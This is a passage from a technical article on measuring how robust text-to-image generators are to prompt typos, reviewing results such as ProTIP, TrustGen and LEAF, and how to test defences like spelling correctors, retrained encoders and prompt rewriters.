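Missed harm can also hide a real difference. When every harm is half a standard deviation, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6.5 points. An equivalence test that uses the same margin in score points for every model reduces both problems. Comparing acceptable-image rates on the same typos is a useful check because those rates don't depend on a significance test.

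A model's accuracy on clean prompts also matters, because it limits how far perturbations can lower its score. When a prompt in *Imag-Eval* combined all seven skills that the benchmark covers, Z-Image Turbo got 98% of the colours right and SDXL only 16%, so typos in colour words could lower SDXL's colour accuracy by at most 16 percentage points.

### Comparing whole curves

Ranking models at a single perturbation rate can be misleading, because one model may handle one typo better while another handles several better. Measuring each model's success rate at several perturbation rates gives a curve for each model. The horizontal axis should show the actual number of changed words, not the nominal rate.

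Graded tests of this kind date back to at least 2022, when *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* set five severity levels for character and word changes and one for sentence changes, giving 60 variants of 16 perturbations. Its tasks included text-to-image generation.

A point for zero changed words is also useful. The experimenter generates a second set of images from the clean prompt and tests them as if they came from a perturbed prompt. With ProTIP's error rates, about 95% of these tests should give a harmless label. A much lower figure would suggest a fault in the procedure.

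If one curve is higher at every rate, that model is more robust to this kind of typo, apart from sampling error. Curves that cross need more thought. Here are two invented models on 12-word prompts:

| Changed words | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 35% | 57% |
| **Plain average** | 63% | 74% |

The plain average, which is close to the area under the curve, favours Model H. But it gives four typos as much weight as one, and few people make four typos in a short prompt. It is better to weight each point by how often it occurs:

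share of prompts harmed = Σ *w*ₖ (1 − *R*ₖ)

where *R*ₖ is the success rate with *k* changed words and *w*ₖ is the chance that a user changes *k* words by accident. In the table below, the weights come from the binomial distribution. (The few prompts with more than four typos count as having four.)

| Chance of a typo per word | Harmed with Model G | Harmed with Model H |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
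| 5% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 12.2% |

Model G is better for people who misspell fewer than about 1 word in 15, and Model H is better for the rest. A report should give this crossover point instead of calling one model better overall. The experimenter can bootstrap a confidence interval for it by resampling whole prompts and recalculating both curves each time.

Whether a model meets a verification target can also depend on the perturbation rate. Model G meets an 80% target only when one word in the prompt is changed, while Model H just reaches it when two are changed.

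Comparing two models separately at four perturbation rates requires 98.75% intervals to keep the chance of any false difference within 5%. That chance grows with the number of models. Eight models form 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally robust, 95% intervals would still indicate a difference for 1.4 pairs on average.

### ProTIP's results for three models

Zhang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL trained with adversarial diffusion distillation. They used randomly chosen captions from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, as prompts.

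Their results cover three different numbers of prompts. The example with 347 harmless typos out of 400 concerns one prompt, as do the main plots of the success rate at 10% and 20%. A set of 107 prompts serves only to check the method's accuracy on version 1.5. For those prompts, the team calculated how far ProTIP's result was from a reference value based on many more images and typos:

relative error = |reference − result| / reference

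This error shrank as the number of typos grew, but it doesn't show which version is more robust. The best evidence for comparing the versions is a table of averages over 36 prompts.

The table gives the average number of typos that received each label before the last of the five looks, so it omits those that needed the last look. If each prompt had 400 typos, as in the one-prompt example, the omitted typos are the remainder. Counting them all as harmful gives a lower limit on the success rate, and counting them all as harmless gives an upper limit.

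| Model and rate | Harmless before last look | Harmful before last look | Remainder | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 10% | 266 | 103 | 31 | 66.5–74% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 20% | 206 | 163 | 31 | 51.5–59% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 10% | 254 | 108 | 38 | 63.5–73% |
| SDXL-Turbo, 10% | 262 | 112 | 26 | 65.5–72% |

At a 10% perturbation rate, none of the three models averages 80%, even at the upper limit, so the one-prompt example, at 86.75%, was clearly easier than average.

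The effect of the perturbation rate is convincing. For version 1.5, the ranges at 10% and 20% don't overlap, and harmful labels before the last look rose by 60 per prompt, or 15 percentage points. The prompts vary a lot, but we can bound the variation from the published standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a sum can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations. The share of harmful labels therefore has a standard deviation between prompts of at most 18.5 points at the 10% rate and 23 points at the 20% rate. With 36 prompts at each rate, the standard error of the difference is at most about 5 points, even without pairing, so the increase is at least about three times the standard error.

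Much of this increase probably occurs because either of two typos can make the prompt fail. For a 12-word caption, the two rates mean one and two changed words if the procedure rounds down. At the midpoint of each range, the success rate falls from about 70% to 55%. If each typo did harm independently, the rate with two typos would be about 50%, or up to 53% after allowing for differences between prompts. So there is no sign here that two typos do more harm together than separately.

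### Is version 1.4 weaker than 1.5?

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues concluded that version 1.4 was less robust to perturbations than version 1.5. They based this on the curves for one prompt and noted that it agreed with three earlier papers. The conference version drops this conclusion, although it still reports more harmful typos for 1.4 on that prompt.

The averages over 36 prompts don't support the claim. Version 1.4 had 108 harmful labels before the last look and version 1.5 had 103, a difference of 1.25 percentage points. The standard error, calculated as before, is up to 4 points. Depending on the labels from the last look, version 1.5 could be about 11 points better or 6.5 points worse.

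A paired analysis, which compares the two versions prompt by prompt, might show a difference that isn't visible in these averages. Zhang and colleagues say that their prompts and results are public, so this analysis wouldn't require new images if both versions received the same original prompts. It would still be possible if the typos differed between versions, but the results would be noisier.

There is also reason to expect only a small difference, since the two versions have the same structure and Zhang and colleagues describe each later version as a further-trained form of the previous one. If that training left the text encoder unchanged, "daog" produces the same vectors in both versions, and any difference in robustness must arise during denoising. Running a few prompts through both encoders and comparing the vectors would show whether the encoder changed.

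SDXL-Turbo does differ from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in its text encoders. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that SDXL combines the CLIP text encoder of version 1.5 with a second, larger one. Yet SDXL-Turbo's range of 65.5–72% largely overlaps version 1.5's 66.5–74% and is slightly lower, so the extra encoder brought no clear gain in ProTIP's test.

The test also labelled typos sooner for SDXL-Turbo, with an average of 200 per prompt at the first look, compared with 168 for version 1.5 and 148 for version 1.4. SDXL-Turbo had both more harmful and more harmless labels at that look. This may be because its pictures vary less between seeds, which makes small rises and falls in the score large relative to the variation. If so, the test also detects more of the harmful typos for SDXL-Turbo, and the model's true success rate compares better with version 1.5's than it appears to in the table. Checking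 this would require the standard deviation of each model's clean scores, because the published averages aren't enough.

### Benchmarks that cover many models

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 models on 12 aspects, including robustness, and found that no model was best on all of them. It is one of three papers that the ProTIP preprint cites for the weakness of version 1.4. The paper's benchmark, HEIM, is now mainly of historical interest, but the team released its generated images and human ratings, so researchers could score the images again with a newer judge.

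Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, introduced TrustGen, which tests eight more recent generators. Its robustness score is

score = (1 − |*c* − *c*′| / *c*) × 100%

where *c* is the CLIP score for the original description and *c*′ the score after the perturbation. The accompanying text says that a higher score means greater sensitivity, but the formula gives the opposite, and the team's own discussion of the results treats high scores as good.

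The table adds a column with the score that the formula gives for each model's average CLIP scores.

| Model | Average CLIP score, original → perturbed | Score from these averages | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolors | 32.62 → 32.18 | 98.7 | 94.77 |
| FLUX-1.1-Pro | 32.05 → 32.00 | 99.8 | 94.73 |
| HunyuanDiT | 33.32 → 33.05 | 99.2 | 94.44 |
| DALL-E 3 | 32.97 → 33.16 | 99.4 | 94.42 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 32.77 → 32.86 | 99.7 | 94.34 |
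| SD-3.5-large | 33.44 → 32.58 | 97.4 | 94.03 |
| SD-3.5-large-turbo | 32.56 → 31.87 | 97.9 | 93.48 |
| Playground-v2.5 | 33.64 → 32.27 | 95.9 | 92.98 |

The two columns give different scores and rank the models differently. Kolors has the best published score, but its average CLIP score fell more than that of four other models. This is most likely because the team calculated a score for each description and then averaged the scores. The formula takes an absolute value, so random rises count as losses and add to the falls instead of cancelling them out, as they would in the averages.

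If the team compared one image with one image, different seeds alone could explain nearly all of the published losses, without any perturbation. Two images from the same prompt have CLIP scores that differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average. With a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 2, that is a loss of 6.8%, which gives a score of 93.2. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the score is 94.9. The published scores run from 92.98 to 94.77. The averages are more informative, and they suggest that most of the eight models lost little on this measure.

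TrustGen's perturbations also extend well beyond typos to emojis, hashtags, obscure words, keywords translated into Chinese and off-topic text. A model trained on Chinese captions has an advantage on the translated words. Off-topic text may add things that a faithful picture should show, so it isn't clearly a perturbation in the sense used here. Huang and colleagues set no perturbation rate, so their results can't be plotted as a curve.

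### Evidence on current generators

Many newer generators use a larger text encoder than Stable Diffusion 1.5 does. According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a language model that handles syntax and spelling better than CLIP. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) adds that T5 was trained only on text and can take up to 512 tokens in FLUX.1, so a typo that splits a word into more tokens is much less likely to push the end of the prompt over the limit.

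T5 learned from large amounts of ordinary text, which probably included many misspellings, so it may well recover "daog" more often than CLIP. But a better encoder doesn't make a generator robust to every change of wording. In *MetaLogic*, regrouping the terms of a prompt (the associative law) led to mismatched pictures 73% of the time for Flux.dev and DALL-E 3. Prompts with "or" led to mismatches 62% of the time, compared with 45% for prompts with "and".

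*Imag-Eval* contains the most recent typo test and covers Gemini 3.1 Flash and Z-Image Turbo as well as older models. When Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque added typos and synonyms to some prompts, the text in the images, such as the words on a sign, differed more from what the prompt asked for. But they counted it as an error when a model replaced the specified typo with another misspelling, which happened in 30% of the failures they examined. Their test therefore partly measures how faithfully a model copies typos, not whether it produces what the user intended despite them, as a robustness test should. They also used a single seed, so they couldn't separate the effect of a typo from ordinary variation between seeds.

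Other work tests newer models without comparing them. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL on perturbed prompts, but it compared two ways of training each model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues plotted SDXL's CLIP score against the number of changed characters. A comparison would need a similar curve, but they used a search to choose the changes.

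None of these works reports a success rate for random typos at different perturbation rates on a generator from 2025 or 2026. ProTIP's figures can't be used to infer those success rates, because the newer models have different encoders and often different designs.

Services that rewrite the prompt before drawing it also complicate comparisons between models. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 alone had a strict score of 14.9, below Nano Banana Pro's 23.9. Its score rose to 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, but barely changed with another rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B. The prompts contained no deliberate typos, but a ranking on perturbed prompts can likewise reverse when one of the models gets a good rewriter.

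A rewriter may also correct a typo before the image model receives the prompt. The success rate then describes the whole service, which matters to its users but is little evidence about the image model. If the service returns the rewritten prompt, the experimenter can check whether the typo is still there. Turning the rewriter off, where possible, allows the image model to be tested alone.

Rewriters usually produce a different text each time, so each image should come from a fresh request. Reusing one rewritten prompt for a whole set of images would make an unlucky rewrite look like the effect of a typo. Services can also change without notice, so alternating clean and perturbed requests is safer than running all the clean ones first. Some requests may produce no image. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque could not get some of Gemini's images because of content filters and budget limits,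 and they excluded the model from part of their analysis. If a typo triggers a filter, the user gets nothing, so dropping these cases would make the service look more robust than it is.

### What a comparison must state

- The exact version of each model, its text encoders, and the dates of the run for an online service.
- Whether a rewriter or spelling checker changes the prompt first.
- The sampler, number of steps, guidance scale and image size for each model.
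- The source, number and length of the prompts, with the full list of perturbed texts.
- The random procedure for the typos, the real number of changed words, and the share of typos that the meaning check discarded.
- The number of images and seeds per prompt, and whether the tests share a set of clean images.
- The judge and its version, the statistical test, and the smallest drop that counts as harm.
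- How the count treats refusals and missing images.
- Each model's acceptable-image rate on the clean prompts, and how much its scores vary between seeds.
- The success rate for every prompt at every perturbation rate, including the number of undecided typos.
- The average paired difference at each rate, with an interval over prompts and the total number of comparisons.

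## Measuring whether a defence helps

A defence can correct the prompt before it reaches the generator, or make the generator less sensitive to typos. Either way, the experimenter measures the success rate with and without the defence on the same saved list of perturbed prompts, then compares the results prompt by prompt, as with two model versions.

The meaning check has to come before the defence. If it came afterwards, it would discard prompts in which a corrector had turned a typo into the wrong word, and those failures should count against the corrector.

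### Clean prompts need the defence too

A defence that replaced every prompt with "a dog" would stop typos from affecting the pictures, so its success rate would be perfect if the reference were the defended model's own images from clean prompts. The experimenter should therefore run the clean prompts through the defence as well, and compare all the defended images with those that the *undefended* model generates from the clean prompts.

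Most prompts from careful typists contain no typo, so even rare damage to clean prompts matters. If *q* is the share of prompts with a typo, *g* the rise in the success rate on those prompts, and *h* the share of clean prompts that the defence damages, then

net gain = *qg* − (1 − *q*)*h*

Suppose a corrector raises the success rate on misspelt prompts by 15 points and damages 5% of clean ones. For 12-word prompts, the result depends on the typist:

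| Chance of a typo per word | Prompts with a typo | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.5% | −0.7 |
| 5% | 46% | +4.2 |
| 10% | 72% | +9.4 |

This corrector helps only people who misspell more than about 2.4% of their words.

When a corrector restores the original prompt exactly, it is fairer to assume the image test's false-alarm rate of about 5% than to count the typo as harmless without generating any images. The undefended model is subject to those false alarms, so exempting the corrector would make it appear to gain up to five points without improving any images.

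### Spelling correctors

Zhang and colleagues tested three free tools: Autocorrect and Pyspellchecker, which correct individual words, and Gramformer, which corrects grammar. Each tool processed the perturbed prompts before ProTIP estimated the success rate as usual. Autocorrect did best overall across 36 randomly chosen prompts. The paper presents the results as plots, without average gains or paired intervals, so it is hard to judge how reliable the ranking is.

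The test also favoured spelling correctors, because every typo was a small character edit of the kind they are built to fix, and the prompts were photo captions made up mostly of common words. The paper doesn't describe running clean prompts through the tools, so the damage *h* is unknown.

*How to Write a Spelling Corrector* describes a simple method that shows what can go wrong. If a word isn't in the dictionary, the program looks for dictionary words one edit away, then two, and picks the most common. Working through the five example typos from ProTIP by hand gives:

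| Typo | Some candidates one edit away | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|
| daog | dog, dang | dog |
| garss | grass, gars | grass |
| whote | white, whole, whose, wrote | depends on the word counts |
| bll | ball, bell, bill, bull, all | all |
| rad | none needed, as "rad" is a word | no change |

A defence that changes "a dog playing with a red bll" to "a dog playing with a red all" has not improved the prompt, and may have made it worse, because the generator might have recovered "ball" from the misspelling.

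A spelling corrector can damage a prompt that has no typos by changing names and invented words. For example, DreamBooth teaches a generator a particular object from a few photographs, and users refer to that object with a made-up word, as in "a photo of sks backpack". A corrector could change "sks" to "sky" or "asks", and the model would draw a different backpack. A list of protected words helps, but it can't include every artist or fictional character.

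Typos that form real words cause the opposite problem, because a dictionary-based corrector leaves them unchanged. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues let a search change any two characters, it turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and the generator drew what the altered prompts described. The meaning check normally discards such typos, even though a user who types "beer" by mistake still wants a bear. Real-word errors are common, and a corrector that uses context could repair many of them, so they deserve a separate test scored against the intended prompt.

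### Retraining the text encoder

A defence inside the model doesn't need to guess which word the user meant. The retrained CLIP encoder of Abad Rocamora and colleagues is one example. Their method, called LEAF, minimises the gap between the vectors of misspelt and correct text:

min_θ Σ max_{*S*′} ‖*f*_CLIP(*S*) − *f*_θ(*S*′)‖²

Here *f*_CLIP is the original encoder, *f*_θ the one in training, and *S*′ any version of the text *S* within the allowed number of character edits. Finding the true maximum takes too long, so the training uses a shortcut for each text:

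1. Pick 50 random positions and try a space at each.
2. Keep the position where the space shifts the vector most.
3. Try 50 random characters there, and train on the most damaging one.

This took 3 seconds per batch of 128 texts, while a more thorough search took 118 seconds. The new encoder replaces the old one in Stable Diffusion, and the denoiser needs no retraining.

To test the result, the team searched for damaging edits against each encoder separately. The table shows average CLIP scores against the original captions, first for the original encoder and then for the retrained one.

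| Captions and generator | No edits | One character | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 31.5 / 31.0 | 27.5 / 28.0 | 23.0 / 25.2 |
| MS-COCO, SDXL | 31.9 / 31.8 | 28.3 / 29.4 | 24.7 / 27.1 |
| Flickr30k, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33.3 / 32.6 | 30.7 / 30.4 | 27.7 / 28.4 |
| Flickr30k, SDXL | 33.9 / 33.8 | 31.2 / 31.6 | 28.3 / 29.8 |

The retrained encoder clearly helped when prompts had two edits, though it did slightly worse than the original encoder on clean prompts. With one edit it helped less, and for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, it scored slightly lower than the original. That difference is probably not due to chance, since each condition had 5,000 images. Yet the retrained encoder's score fell by only 2.3 points from its own clean result, compared with 2.6 for the original. A success rate that used each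 encoder's own clean images as the reference could therefore favour the encoder that produced worse images.

The vectors also improved much more than the pictures did. On MS-COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the retrained encoder's vectors after three edits had an average similarity of 0.60 to the clean ones, compared with 0.56 for the original encoder after one edit. But the CLIP score was lower in the first case (22.6) than in the second (27.5), so similarity between text vectors can't replace a test on images. The two measures disagree possibly because LEAF stabilises a single vector for the whole text, while Stable Diffusion uses the vectors for all the tokens.

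An encoder can also become too insensitive to spelling. If the training includes "beer" as a misspelling of "bear", the encoder learns to confuse the two. CLIP's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5% when the team allowed edits that form new English words, but only to 72.6% when they excluded those edits. A test of a retrained encoder should include pairs of clean prompts that differ by one letter, such as "a bear on a table" and "a beer on a table", and check that the pictures still differ.

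Protection against typos doesn't necessarily extend to rewording. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, used several CLIP encoders to search a video collection with 190 queries, then altered the queries and measured how much the ranking of results changed. The encoder retrained on character edits was among the most stable under typos, punctuation and similar changes, but synonyms and paraphrases still changed its rankings a lot. The test used image search, so the pattern may differ for image generation. Tran and Rossetto also point out that the symbols and digits in LEAF's edits are unlike what users usually type. Rerunning ProTIP with the retrained encoder and ordinary random typos would show how much the retraining helps in everyday use.

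### Disturbing the vectors during training

A third kind of defence trains the denoiser, rather than the text encoder, to handle damaged input. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* tested two ways of damaging the encoder's output vectors for the prompt. *Masking* replaces a random share of the token vectors with zeros, and *noise convolution* multiplies each number in the chosen vectors by random noise. The team used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL on objects such as a backpack, a cat and a clock, once without damage and once with each kind.

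For the robustness test, GPT-4o wrote misspelt prompts such as "a phoo of sks bakcpack". The team generated an image from each prompt and measured the distance between its CLIP vector and that of a training photograph. The paper's summary gives averages of 65.0% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 66.0% for SDXL. It describes these as the share of cases where the augmented models did better, but contradicts this by adding that lower is better.

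The distances for individual prompts show that lower is better for the distances but higher is better for the percentages. For the cat, at least one of the two augmented models was closer to the photograph than the ordinary model on 10 of 14 prompts, which matches the published 71.43%. The same count for the backpack is 31 of 49, which also matches the published figure.

This count also makes the result look much stronger than it is. The ordinary model has to beat both of the others, so if all three were equally good, it would lose about 67% of the time. The published averages are slightly below that. On the backpack prompts for Stable Diffusion 3, the masking model alone beat the ordinary one 24 times out of 49, and the noise model only 16 times. The paper concludes that the method significantly improves robustness, but these percentages don't support that.

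The method may still work, because this test was a poor way to detect an effect. Resemblance to one photograph depends on pose and background as well as on whether the model drew the right object. A better test would compare each augmented model separately with the ordinary one, use many seeds, and include correctly spelt prompts.

### Rewriting the prompt with a language model

A language model can use the whole sentence to repair a typo. It would probably recover "ball" from "a white dog plays with a red bll", and it might change "beer" to "bear" in "a big burly grizzly beer". But it can also add details the user didn't ask for, or "correct" an unusual request, such as a green dog.

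A rewriter can also raise scores on prompts without typos, as one did in *GenOlympiad*, so a higher score on misspelt prompts wouldn't show that it had repaired the typos. The experimenter can separate the two effects with four acceptable-image rates, as in this invented example:

| | No rewriter | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts | 80% | 90% |
| Misspelt prompts | 70% | 86% |
| **Loss from typos** | 10 points | 4 points |

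Misspelt prompts gain 16 points, but clean prompts gain 10 as well, so only 6 points come from better handling of typos.

Telling the rewriter to "correct only the spelling" is a different defence from telling it to "make this a better image prompt", and the experimenter should test the two separately. Under the first instruction, the rewriter should return a clean prompt unchanged, which a program can check without generating any images. For the second, people or another language model can compare the rewritten text with the user's original and count what the rewriter dropped, changed or added.

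All the images should be checked against the same questions, written from the *original* prompt. An image of the dog and ball on a beach at sunset may match the rewritten text perfectly, but it lacks the green grass from the original. These questions can miss additions, such as a second dog, so at least a sample of images should also be checked for things the user didn't request.

### A search that knows about the defence

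Results on random typos don't show how well a defence works against an attacker, who can look for the typos it handles badly. A corrector that repairs 95% of the dog prompt's 2,426 one-edit typos still leaves about 120 for an attacker to try.

The experimenter can find those 120 without generating any images, by running all 2,426 typos through the corrector and listing the ones it doesn't restore. Only those need images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which attacks on language models easily broke typo correctors, although researchers had at first thought correction would be enough.

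Their training experiments show a similar gap. When a search chose the edits to news texts, training CLIP's text encoder on random edits raised its accuracy by 9.9 percentage points, while training it on the worst of 50 candidates at each step raised it by 18.7 points. Training on random edits therefore gave only about half the protection, at least in text classification.

An experimenter should search for damaging typos with the defence in place, so that every trial prompt passes through both the defence and the generator. A common mistake is to run the search against the undefended model and then pass the typos it finds through the defence. The defence may have removed the weaknesses those typos exploit but introduced others that the search had no chance to find. The search by Gao and colleagues needs only the finished images, so it can run with any corrector or rewriter in place. A search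 that uses gradients may fail only because it can't calculate them through a spelling corrector, and such a failure isn't evidence that the system is robust.

The search should have the same budget with and without the defence, and the meaning check should apply to the text the attacker types. If the defence is a rewriter, each trial image needs a fresh rewrite, and the experimenter should use new rewrites and new seeds to retest the typos the search finds.
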